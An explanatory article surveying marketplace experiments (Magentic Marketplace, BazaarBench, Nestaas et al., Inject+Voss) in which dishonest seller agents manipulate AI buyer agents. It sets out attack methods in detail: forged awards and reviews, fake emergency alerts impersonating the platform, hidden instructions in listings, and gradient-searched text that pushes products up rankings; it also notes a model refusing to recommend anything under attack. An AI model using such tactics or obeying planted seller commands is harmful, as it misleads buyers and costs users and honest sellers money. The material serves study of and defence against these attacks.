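# Manipulation of AI buyer agents by dishonest seller agents in marketplace experiments

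## How buyer and seller agents are tested in a simulated market

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses each step of a task and carries it out with software tools. A *buyer agent* searches, bargains and pays on behalf of a user. A *seller agent* describes, offers and sells goods or services on behalf of a business or a person. Since 2024, researchers have built simulated markets in which these agents trade with each other. They make some of the seller agents cheat to see how often dishonest sellers win a sale or a better price from buyer agents.

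*Manipulation* means a seller's attempt to change a purchase through false claims, pressure, impersonation or embedded instructions instead of a better offer. It does not include hard bargaining, such as opening with a high price and refusing to lower it, even if this costs the buyer money.

Researchers use simulations because in a real shop an outsider rarely knows the true condition of the goods or what the purchase was worth to the customer. The designers of a simulation set both in advance, so they can check every claim against them. They can also repeat a purchase with one sentence of the product description changed, and no customer loses money. Real markets are also opening to these agents. On 13 October 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify gave outside agents a way to search its catalogue of over a billion products and to pay, according to Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped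 Shopify’s Catalog*. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank financial agents from Level 0, where the agent only advises, to Level 3, where no human oversees individual transactions. In most of the marketplace experiments, the buyer agent is near the top of that scale because it pays without asking anyone.

### One purchase, from request to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reduces a purchase, such as enchiladas and a drink from a restaurant with outdoor seating, to five actions: searching, sending text messages, sending order proposals, paying, and receiving what the other side has sent. The buyer agent starts with information that no seller has written: the user's request in ordinary language, the average price of such an order, and an instruction to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest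 price.

The buyer agent first sees the seller's words when it searches and the market returns a set of businesses with their names and descriptions. A *listing* is the text and data that a seller uses to present itself or its product, and that the buyer agent reads before choosing. It can be a sentence about a restaurant's cooking or a set of data fields. In the Shopify test, each model saw a product's title, store, price, star rating, review count, one-line summary and first three features.

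Next, the buyer agent writes to some businesses to ask about seating and price, and the sellers answer in free text. Messages give a dishonest seller more opportunity to manipulate the buyer than a listing does, because a seller agent can tailor each answer to what the buyer agent has just revealed.

A willing seller then sends a *proposal*, a structured offer that the buyer agent can accept by paying. It consists mainly of item names, quantities and prices, which leaves less room for rhetoric, though the seller still fills in the fields. Some markets also allow free text in offers. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market with 31 types of action. Ten of them, including offers and counter-offers, accept free text, which the platform stores without interpreting.

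The buyer agent pays by naming the proposal it accepts. The seller need not send anything new at this point, but the listing and earlier messages usually remain in the model's context, so a claim from the search stage can still influence the payment decision. In markets with delivery, the seller has another chance to manipulate the buyer after the deal, and may press it to confirm the transaction before the goods are due.

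Few experiments include every stage. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, in Search Engine Journal, describes a Christmas-shopping test from November 2026 in which agents could search ten listings, ask the user a question, and buy. The sellers could not reply to the agents, so all the deception was in the listings. A bargaining experiment may instead have one seller, no search, and a long exchange of messages and prices. A model that resists manipulation in one of these settings may not resist it in the other.

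### Tampering with facts and tampering with orders

To choose between offers, a buyer agent needs instructions from the user and the company that runs the agent, as well as facts about the offers. Sellers can try to manipulate either the instructions or the facts.

*False evidence* goes after the facts. The seller invents an award, a rating or a body of reviews, or overstates the condition of the goods, for instance by advertising a phone in "good" condition as "like new". Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, put the mechanism into a formula. Their buyer agents see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's reputation, and learn the true quality only after paying. Leaving aside any compensation for a false claim, the buyer's utility is

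U = V(true quality) − P(advertised quality).

Because a product's price depends on its advertised quality while its value depends on its actual quality, a buyer agent that reasons correctly from a false claim about quality will still overpay.

*Pressure* also distorts what the buyer agent believes, though less visibly. A seller that invents a deadline makes it seem riskier to keep looking, and one that spreads alarm about rivals, say with a made-up hygiene scandal, makes the alternatives seem worse. In both cases the buyer agent still tries to get its user the best deal, but it misjudges its other options and may stop searching too early.

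In *platform impersonation*, the seller tries to direct the buyer agent with a message that appears to come from the marketplace, its administrator or the system running the agent. The buyer agent has good reason to follow genuine notices from those sources, so it may follow the forged one too.

*Embedded instructions* have the same aim but don't require a forged sender. The seller puts a command in the listing or a message, sometimes where a human reader would not see it, so that the buyer agent will treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the seller's text in one input, and does not always distinguish instructions it should follow from information it should only consider.

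Forged reviews and planted commands require different defenses. A buyer agent that trusts forged reviews is still working for its user, and access to the true record would correct its choice. A buyer agent that obeys a planted command may pay the wrong seller even when it has every price and rating right. Neither checking ratings nor filtering out commands protects against both attacks.

Actual messages often combine several kinds of manipulation. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that an agent's opponent can send to earn more money. One message, from an auction, posed as a notice from the test's supervisors and announced an invented rule about which bids would count, so it combined impersonation with a false claim of fact. They avoid having to classify such messages by defining an adversary only by outcomes, so any conduct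 that reliably leaves the other side worse off counts. This makes measurement straightforward, but it puts a tough but honest bargainer in the same class as a fraud.

### What the purchase was worth

Counting outcomes in money requires a measure of *consumer utility*, which is what the purchase is worth to the user minus the price paid. The formula comes from the Magentic Marketplace:

U = V × F − P

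V is the dollar value of having the need met, and P is the price. F, for fit, is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the wanted items, so that a purchase at the average price gives the user utility equal to the restaurant's revenue.

Suppose the enchiladas and the drink average $20 in total. V is then $40, and three possible purchases come out as follows.

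| Purchase | F | P | U = 40 × F − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller, every need met | 1 | $18 | 22 |
| Manipulator without outdoor seating | 0 | $17 | −17 |
| Manipulator, every need met, higher price | 1 | $24 | 16 |

The manipulator without outdoor seating is the cheapest of the three and by far the worst choice. The user saves $1 compared with the honest seller but ends up $39 worse off, because the meal is worth nothing without the outdoor seating. Paying $24 leaves the user $6 worse off than buying from the honest seller, but still better off than skipping dinner, which counts as zero.

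The $6 loss is a price difference and would be the same whatever V was, but the $39 loss equals V minus $1 and would shrink to $29 if V were $30. The all-or-nothing measure of fit is also harsh, since a real diner might get some value from enchiladas served indoors. Comparisons between models within one market depend less on these choices than the dollar figures do.

Bargaining experiments use a measure similar to utility called *surplus*, which is what one side gains from a deal compared with walking away. A *reservation price* is the highest price a buyer would pay, or the lowest a seller would accept. In one of the games in *Profit is the Red Team*, the buyer values a good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40, so these are their reservation prices. Both sides gain from a deal at any price between the two, a range called the *zone of possible agreement*. The buyer's surplus is 80 minus the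 price, and the seller's is the price minus 40. At a price of 60, each side gains 20. At 75, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 35. A buyer who agrees to 85 has a surplus of −5 and would have done better to walk away. When the fit is 1, consumer utility equals the buyer's surplus.

### Three ways to count the damage

The *share of purchases redirected* is the fraction of purchases that manipulation moves to the manipulator. It is easy to count, since the researcher only has to see whom the buyer agent paid, but it doesn't measure how much the user lost. In the Christmas-shopping test, nine models bought a planted fake deal in 1,202 of 3,239 purchases, or 37%.

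*Surplus lost* is the buyer's surplus under honest conditions minus the surplus under manipulation. If a manipulative restaurant without outdoor seating takes ten out of a hundred purchases from the honest restaurant, users lose 390 in total, or an average of 3.90 per purchase across the hundred. The measure also includes losses when the buyer agent stays with the same seller but pays more, which a count of redirected purchases would miss.

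*Unsafe deals completed* is the share of sellers' committed transactions that were completed although the item was unavailable or its condition overstated. In BazaarBench, a transaction is committed once the buyer and seller have an accepted offer or a scheduled meeting or shipment, and completed once both have confirmed it on the platform. Because confirmation does not prove that the buyer received what the seller promised, Wang, Shi and colleagues compare the deals with records of who held which item and in what condition. The measure does not require an estimate of what the goods are worth to anyone, but it gives a phone one grade worse than advertised the same weight as a phone that never existed.

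A manipulator can also redirect a purchase without harming the user. Suppose the restaurant with the invented award did have outdoor seating, served everything on the list and charged $18. The purchase would count as redirected, but the user's utility would be 22, the same as from the honest restaurant. At $16, the user would be better off by 2. The honest restaurant loses the sale, and later customers may also be harmed if other sellers learn that invented awards win sales. A high share of redirected purchases is therefore evidence that a buyer agent can be steered, but whether its user is worse off depends on the prices and on how well the restaurants fit the request.

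### Why every result needs a control

*Susceptibility* is the change in purchases or in value lost when manipulation is added to an honest control condition. Without the control, a researcher would blame manipulation for sales the seller would have made anyway. If three restaurants are equally good, each can expect about a third of the orders. If one invents an award and then receives 40%, the award has raised its share by about 7 percentage points.

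Many things other than dishonesty sway a buyer agent. MIT Media Lab researchers ran over 80,000 experiments with 17 agents in a web shop and found that list order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges strongly influenced the agents' choices. In the Christmas-shopping test, the fake deal made up 65% of purchases when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed anywhere else, so the author changed the order on every trip. Each model also needs its own baseline because models have different preferences. Given the same 20 coffees and the same request, Claude Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews.

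A bad price is weak evidence by itself that a seller was dishonest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers, and traded the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the average price was $24.18 when the stronger model, Opus, sold to a buyer on the weaker Haiku, and $18.63 when Opus was also the buyer. The people with the weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. If an experiment changed the buyer's model and the seller's honesty at the same time, a gap of that size could be mistaken for the effect of dishonesty.

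Experiments use different controls. One control keeps the seller but replaces its text with an honest version. The Christmas-shopping test instead removed the fake deal and ran every shelf again, and 78% of purchases then went to the listing with the best genuine rating. Wang, Politi and colleagues ran the same fixed agent against an opponent for 20 episodes before the search for profitable messages and 20 episodes after it.

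An honest control is hard to arrange because seller agents may exaggerate without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), sellers of software tools were told only to compete, and under every seller model their claims grew beyond what the tools deliver. In BazaarBench, 33.4% of completed deals were unsafe when sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, but 15.4% were also unsafe under ordinary instructions. The 18-point difference measures the effect of the instruction to cheat, and is smaller than the difference from a market of truthful sellers would be.

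The same comparisons also test a *buyer-side safeguard*, which is an instruction, check or limit on the buyer agent meant to reduce its susceptibility. The honest market matters as much as the dishonest one in these tests, because a buyer agent that refused every offer would never pay a manipulator or complete an unsafe deal, but its user would get a utility of zero instead of the 22 available from the honest restaurant.

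## Earlier tests with product listings and bargaining agents, 2024 to mid-2025

Before anyone simulated a whole market, researchers tested parts of one separately. Some changed the text of a listing and recorded what a language model then recommended. Others had two agents negotiate, often over a price. They used models such as Llama-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer ones have since replaced, so the figures in this section are a poor guide to how often the same tricks work on today's agents.

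Dishonest sellers first appear in this literature in *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which describes 12 possible attacks on a hypothetical general-purpose assistant. In one, a user asks for cheap, comfortable t-shirts, and the assistant recommends poor products because a malicious seller has added labels such as "Best Seller" to their descriptions and flooded the shop with fake positive reviews. In another, the seller retouches the product photos and hides instructions in the image background, where a person would not notice them. Mo and colleagues ran no experiments and argued instead from attacks that had already worked on language models and from reports of fake reviews in ordinary online shops. This evidence made the threat plausible but could not show how often it would succeed.

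### Text that moves a product up the list

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, put a number on one version of the attack. They gave Llama-2 a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines, each with a name, description, price, rating and capacity, and a user's request for an affordable one. In one listing they inserted a short extra text, which they found by automated search. The search looked for the text s that minimises

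L(s) = −log p("1. [target product]" | prompt containing s),

where p is the probability that the model opens its answer with the target product in first place. The search starts from a row of placeholder symbols. In each round it picks one token (a word or fragment of a word) and replaces it with one that the model's gradients, a measure of how each change would affect L, mark as promising. This requires access to the inside of the model, so Kumar and Lakkaraju used one whose weights are public.

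The resulting text was gibberish to a human reader, but it moved products up the model's recommendations. A $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended reached first place after 100 rounds. In a sample answer, the model described it as relatively inexpensive, although the same catalogue had a machine for $29. An $89 machine that had usually come second took 1,000 rounds to settle in first place.

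These results came from a catalogue in a fixed order, and shuffling it weakened the attack considerably. Kumar and Lakkaraju compared the rankings with and without the text on 200 shuffled lists. The expensive machine moved up in about 40% of cases and stayed in place in the rest. For the $89 machine, the text lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. When they also shuffled the list while searching for the text, the resulting text helped both products far more reliably. Randomising the order of listings would therefore protect a shop only against attackers who hadn't planned for it.

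Gibberish is also easy to spot. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) addressed that weakness with a method designed to produce natural-sounding text that raises a product's rank and is hard to flag.

### Attacks on working search engines

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that a seller on the open web can manipulate a model's recommendations without seeing inside the model. They set up 50 web pages for made-up cameras, books and news stories, and asked two commercial services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to search them and recommend something. Most of their attacks were handwritten instructions embedded in the pages, sometimes in white text too small to read.

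Bing recommended a camera promoted by the attack 2.5 times as often as a comparable camera without it. Bing had always recommended both when there was no attack, so the lead came from Bing leaving out the other camera. The fictitious cameras had the following results against real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

| Camera | How often Bing recommended it |
|---|---|
| Fictitious, honest page | 34.0% |
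| Fictitious, page with embedded instructions | 59.4% |
| Real brand | 57.9% |

The instructions added 25 percentage points, enough to cancel the advantage of a famous name.

Nestaas and colleagues had told the search engine which website to look at, which real shoppers rarely do. To test the attack without this direction, they hid an instruction in a footnote on their own laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and asked Bing general questions about the laboratory. Bing followed the instruction in all five trials and usually left out the laboratory's official website. An attacker would still have to get its page into the search results by ordinary means, a step the researchers did not test.

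An instruction on one page could also promote a different page. In a test with invented newspapers, such instructions got Bing to cite only the promoted newspaper in up to 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% when a product page promoted itself. In 80% of the successful attempts, the answer never mentioned the page that held the instruction, so a seller accused of using this method could plausibly deny involvement.

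Some attacks contained no command. Nestaas and colleagues also rewrote the descriptions that a model reads when it chooses between plugins, which are outside services it can call on. Mild praise made no difference, but extreme claims, including accusations that rival providers had committed serious crimes, raised some plugins from 0% of selections to over 90%. The researchers conclude that the claims work without an explicit instruction. However, the example they print also ends by telling the model which plugin to use, so it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the claims from that of the instruction.

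Later experiments tested false evidence alone, with clearer results. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compared an invented brand with a well-known one that had identical specifications, and changed only the invented brand's sales copy. Claims of authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, and claims of popularity, such as user testimonials, broke the well-known brand's lead in 50% to 73% of cases. Price anchors, scarcity and warnings of loss did so in only 9.6% to 12.9%. A case study in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) resembles the case of Mo and colleagues' t-shirt seller. The model DeepSeek-R1 picked the best product and explained why, then switched to a worse product once that product carried a fake popularity label.

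False claims are also hard to filter out. Nestaas and colleagues note that a majority vote across several sources can settle a simple fact, but it is unclear how a vote would help a model choose between competing cameras. There is no agreed line between manipulation and ordinary marketing. Websites are routinely advised to use the words people are likely to search for. In tests by Nestaas and colleagues, when the attack text did this, the camera it promoted was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% when it did not.

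### Why each seller attacks and all of them lose

If these attacks work, a seller's competitors will want to use them too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four listings and varied how many of them attacked. An honest seller could raise its recommendation rate by attacking, no matter how many rivals already were. Yet when all four attacked, each did worse than when none did. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Here is a version with two sellers and invented numbers. Each cell gives how often the model recommends your product, and an answer may recommend both.

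| | Rival is honest | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| You are honest | 80% | 20% |
| You attack | 95% | 50% |

Attacking gains you 15 points against an honest rival and 30 against an attacking one, so it is the better choice either way. Your rival has the same payoffs, so you both attack and end up at 50% instead of 80%.

The cause of the collective loss varied by model. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when there were several attacks at once. That protects the user from a bad pick but leaves them without an answer, and it hurts honest listings as well as dishonest ones.

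Sellers who compete repeatedly might still hold back from attacks, because their rivals could retaliate later. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a repeated game that accounts for the cost of an attack, its chance of success, how much sellers care about the future and how far attacks degrade the market. In the model, capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The paper suggests making attacks increasingly expensive and building reputation systems that reward long-term cooperation. The result is mathematical, and whether real sellers would respond the same way is an open question.

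### Buyer agents that broke their budgets

Bargaining experiments, unlike the tests above, let the seller respond to the buyer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other, as both buyers and sellers, over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer agent was also given its user's budget, and the seller agent an estimate of its own cost. They had up to 30 rounds, and another model, GPT-4o, judged from each exchange whether the buyer had accepted.

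Each product had five buyer budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the budgets ranged from $32,394 down to about $17,277. At the lowest budget, no deal is possible because the seller may not go below its cost and the buyer may not exceed its budget, so the correct outcome is to walk away.

Some buyer agents spent more than their users' budgets allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in 11.76% of its negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.25%, and the other seven models in less than 5%. All the violations occurred in the three settings where the budget was below the retail price. In those settings, the rates work out to roughly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for GPT-3.5.

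These figures do not show that the sellers successfully manipulated the buyers. Zhu and colleagues had not told the sellers to cheat, and the same weak models also broke their limits when selling. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.91% of negotiations. Failing as both buyers and sellers suggests that the models lost track of their instructions or their arithmetic.

When given generous budgets, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller then made offers near that figure. The seller got the extra money without deceiving the buyer. The researchers treat the disclosure as disobedience because they had told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary. That instruction appears in the core prompt they print but not in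 the fuller version in their appendix, so it is hard to say how clearly the agents had been warned. Even when they did not overpay, buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels.

The choice of seller model also affected the discount far more than the choice of buyer model. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models, compared with 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. This is another reason to keep the models fixed when testing a seller's honesty.

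### A contest in which entrants could attack

The most direct early evidence of one agent manipulating another in conversation came from a competition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in *PNAS* in June 2026.

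The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. Its creator, who worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services, called it "Inject+Voss". Its messages contained commands that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining position, including offers it might be willing to make. Whenever the other agent proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss pressed it with a stock question from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, asking how it was supposed to do that. The injection affected prices only indirectly, by exposing the other side's reservation price, or something close to it, for use in ordinary bargaining.

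Inject+Voss did not win overall, because the ranking also counted how the other agents rated the experience, and it placed in the bottom 4% on that measure. This gives buyers little protection, since the penalty came from the contest's scoring rules and a seller in a one-off sale would not face it. The low average rating probably reflects many failed negotiations, so it may be weaker evidence of resentment than it seems. Ratings varied a great deal across all negotiations but hardly at all among those that ended in a deal.

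The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep the other side from extracting the plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the agent without the safeguards, so it is unknown how much the safeguards contributed to these results.

Other entrants relied on lies. One prompt, modelled on Donald Trump's book *The Art of the Deal*, told the agent to lie about deadlines, make up facts and exaggerate the competition. Another was relentlessly polite, and had the agent ask for a free table while mentioning a group of 21,000 people it supposedly ran, many of them students who might buy furniture. The analysis scored prompts for warmth and dominance but not for honesty, so it cannot show whether lying helped. Dominance is a poor proxy for dishonesty, and its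 effect was small. In the chair sale, dominance had no statistically clear effect on the value claimed. In the negotiations over several issues, when the agents reached a deal, going from the lowest to the highest dominance score added about 41 points to a typical total of around 1,800.

Neither the listing tests nor the bargaining tests could show what happens when a buyer agent can question several sellers and compare their answers. In the listing tests, sellers competed, but the model could not question them and made no payment. In the bargaining tests, the agents could question each other, but each buyer had only one seller. The buyer could not check a claim of scarce stock with another seller, and its only alternative to a bad price was to go without the product. Zhu and colleagues' test also involved no real purchase, and counted a deal as made once GPT-4o judged that the buyer had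 accepted. The Magentic Marketplace, in October 2025, combined competing sellers, conversation and payment in one simulation.

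## The Magentic Marketplace experiment, October 2025

Bansal and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, published the Magentic Marketplace and four experiments on 27 October 2025. One experiment tested whether dishonest sellers could win purchases from buyer agents that could question competing sellers before buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shopped much as it did among honest sellers, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to a seller that had planted instructions in its description.

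### Invented restaurants and contractors

In one version of the marketplace, customers order Mexican food, and in the other they hire contractors to work on their homes. All the customers and businesses are fictitious. A program starts with a list of dishes or services and their average prices. It then writes a request for each customer, who wants one to three of these items and one or two amenities, such as live music at a restaurant or a background check on a contractor's crew. For each request, it creates several businesses. Each sells the requested items at its own price, but only some have the right amenities.

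A language model generates the businesses' names and descriptions. The description of one sample restaurant, Casa Sabor Mexicano, advertises creative cocktails and a lively space but omits that the restaurant has live music, has no parking, and charges $9.51 for nachos. A buyer agent has to message the restaurant to learn these details.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the buyer agents with only honest sellers, comparing them with simple rules such as choosing the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities. The commercial models beat that rule even when they had to find businesses by keyword search. When the market gave them the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total consumer utility. If these models later paid a manipulator, general incompetence would therefore be an unlikely reason.

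### Five ways to write a dishonest description

Bansal and colleagues compared five manipulation tactics with a control, an ordinary description that praised the restaurant's bold flavours. The restaurant versions contained the following elements.

| Condition | False claims about the seller | Accusations against rivals | Orders to the buyer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | None |
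| Authority | Invented awards and certificates | None | None |
| Social proof | Invented popularity and reviews | None | None |
| Loss aversion | None | Contaminated food at nearby restaurants | None |
| Basic injection | None | None | Always choose this seller |
| Strong injection | None | A disease outbreak and credit card fraud | Do not contact the rivals |

Both injections were written to look like messages from the system running the agent, so they were also platform impersonation. The strong injection was written as an emergency alert.

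The manipulative text was in the sellers' descriptions, which a buyer agent reads when it searches. Sellers could in principle have lied in conversation too, since the software lets them send free text, according to its documentation, Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*. A seller agent might have repeated its invented award when a buyer wrote to it. But Bansal and colleagues describe the tactics only as text for the descriptions, and their results do not separate the effect of a description from that of anything the seller wrote later. The experiment is therefore closer to the 2024 listing tests, as a test of manipulation, than the market's design suggests. Buyer agents could talk to several sellers, but the experiment did not test how well they would cope with a seller that changed its story to suit them.

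Bansal and colleagues also do not say how similar the competing businesses were in the manipulation test, although they specify that a separate test of list order used three identical businesses. Even if the sellers differed, comparison with the control condition can show how many purchases a tactic redirected. The results count payments but do not include how much utility users lost through those purchases.

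### Fifteen purchases behind each result

Bansal and colleagues ran each setting five times and report the average number of payments to manipulators, out of a maximum of 3.0. That maximum is most likely the number of customers in each run. Their chart in Microsoft's blog post about the experiment shows payments to manipulators and to other sellers. Sonnet 4.5 reaches about 3 payments under every condition, as it would if three customers each made one purchase.

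Other evidence also suggests that each run had three customers. In a related test of which offers the agents accepted, the percentages include 93.3%, 86.7% and 6.7%, all multiples of one fifteenth, which is what five runs with three customers would produce. The sample market in Microsoft's *Getting Started* guide is called "mexican_3_9", presumably because it has three customers and nine businesses, since Bansal and colleagues use "Mexican 100-300" for a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

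In the blog post, however, Bansal and colleagues write that every experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Those numbers fit their tests of how well the agents shopped among honest sellers but are hard to reconcile with a maximum of three payments.

If there were three customers, each combination of model, tactic and market was tested with 15 purchases. That is enough to detect a tactic that wins every purchase, because a seller with two equally attractive rivals would win all 15 by luck only about once in 14 million tries. But 15 purchases are too few to show that a model is immune, because a buyer agent that falls for a trick 10% of the time would still make no mistakes about one time in five. If the five runs repeated the same three requests, the results are even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a different purchase.

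### Which models paid the manipulators

Bansal and colleagues discuss seven models in the manipulation test. The table combines their results for restaurants and contractors.

| Buyer model | False claims and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly stable | Strong version took about half of restaurant purchases |
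| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to manipulators | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Increase, especially from authority and social proof | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-4B | Increase, especially from authority and social proof | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The best-supported finding is that prompt injection could make buyer agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B pay a dishonest seller. GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, and Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba, are small enough for people to run on their own hardware. When the dishonest seller received every payment, luck is a very unlikely explanation, even with only 15 purchases.

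GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid manipulators more when the description contained false claims of awards or popularity. This agrees with *Incumbent Advantage*, a later listing test in which claims of authority and popularity worked much better than warnings of loss.

The evidence for Gemini is weaker, and the published wording is confusing. Bansal and colleagues write that its mean payment dropped to 1.6 under strong injection in the restaurant market. This follows a discussion of payments to manipulators, and a drop in those would be good for the buyer. In the blog post, however, Bansal and colleagues write that the attack affected payments to *unmanipulated* sellers. The honest sellers therefore probably received 1.6 of the three payments, which left up to 1.4 for the manipulator. Assuming that Gemini completed all its purchases, the manipulator got seven of the 15 payments, or eight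 if the 1.6 was the manipulator's share.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the manipulator would have sold honestly. If it was one of three equally attractive sellers, it would average five of the 15 purchases, but would get seven or more by chance about 20% of the time and eight or more about 9% of the time. If it would normally have sold almost nothing, seven sales would be strong evidence that the attack worked. Bansal and colleagues write only that payments to manipulators were typically below 1.0 for the more resistant models, which is compatible with either case.

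The blog post and the paper also differ on which models did well, and the paper is the safer source for comparing them. In the text of the post, Bansal and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but the paper and the post's own chart show this result for Sonnet 4.5. They also describe GPT-4.1 in a caption as much more vulnerable than Gemini, which contradicts the paper. The accompanying description of the chart lists GPT-4o and leaves out GPT-4.1, so they probably confused the two. The post also mentions a "Qwen2.5-14b-2507", a name that matches none of the models in the study.

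Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-5 with honest sellers but report no manipulation results for it, so the experiment does not show whether OpenAI's flagship model at the time could resist dishonest sellers.

Sonnet 4.5 was tested against five fixed tactics. If a seller's invented award didn't persuade the buyer, the seller could not try another tactic, as a real seller would. In 2026, Microsoft researchers used automated search to look for sales tactics that people might not think of, and other researchers tested newer models on fake deals and hidden instructions.

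### A model that rarely paid anyone

Qwen3-14B paid very little to manipulative and honest sellers alike, so its low payments to manipulators don't show that it resisted manipulation. Bansal and colleagues attribute the low payments to the model's trouble navigating the market and especially making payments.

The researchers read seven of the model's attempts to find out what went wrong. In some, the model stopped before paying. It also confused its role and criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out. In others, it bought too much without any apparent criteria. A model that behaves like this might ignore an invented award because it never gets as far as comparing sellers.

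The number of payments to manipulators does not show whether a model failed in this way or used good judgment. Suppose two models each get 15 shopping tasks, with these invented results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases from honest sellers | 12 | 0 |
| Purchases from the manipulator | 3 | 1 |
| No purchase | 0 | 14 |
| Manipulator's share of all tasks | 20% | 7% |
| Manipulator's share of purchases | 20% | 100% |

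Model B looks safer if the manipulator's sales are divided by the number of tasks and far worse if they are divided by the number of purchases, although one purchase is too few to judge by. Neither percentage shows Model B's main problem, which is that it bought nothing for 14 customers. A useful comparison needs the number of completed purchases alongside the manipulator's share, and the same numbers from an honest market.

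Qwen3-4B shows why Qwen3-14B's result should not be treated as resistance to manipulation. The 4B model, which is smaller but more recent, did make payments, and many of them went to manipulators. A model can therefore become better at completing purchases while also giving dishonest sellers more opportunities. The comparison does not prove that a more capable Qwen3-14B would have been equally easy to fool, since the two models differ in more than their ability to pay.

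### The first offer usually won

Bansal and colleagues also found that buyer agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, a weakness that affects how the manipulation results should be read. In their blog post, they give the following rates for proposals by order of arrival.

| Buyer model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
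| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest rate among the models that made purchases was 60%, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market.

The market's messaging system makes this behaviour possible. Microsoft explains in the protocol that buyer agents have to fetch sellers' replies. An agent that writes to three restaurants and then checks for messages may find only one proposal. It can pay at once or check again later for the others. Most agents paid at once. They probably weren't running out of time, because Microsoft's software allows a buyer agent up to 100 steps by default.

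Bansal and colleagues conclude that a fast response gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but this range is less well supported than the general pattern. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 accepted first proposals only 4.5 times as often as third ones. The ratios are also sensitive to single sales because they are based on 15 purchases. Sonnet 4.5's rates correspond to 14 first proposals and one third proposal. If one of those 14 customers had chosen the third proposal instead, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5.

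Taking the first offer is also harmless if the offers are equally good. Bansal and colleagues argue that a faster seller can beat a better one, but they do not say that the proposals in this test differed in quality. The proposals may have been identical, like the businesses in the list-order test. To show that speed beats quality, experimenters would have to send a worse proposal first and a better one later.

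For manipulation, the preference for early offers matters because a description can win a sale without affecting how the buyer agent compares proposals. It only has to get the agent to write to the seller first. Suppose that three sellers are equally likely to get their proposals in first, and the buyer agent accepts proposals at Gemini's rates. Each seller then wins a third of the sales. Now suppose that an invented award makes the agent write to one seller earlier than to the others, so that this seller's proposal arrives first two times out of three. Its share of sales becomes

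(2/3 × 86.7%) + (1/3 × 6.7%) ≈ 60%.

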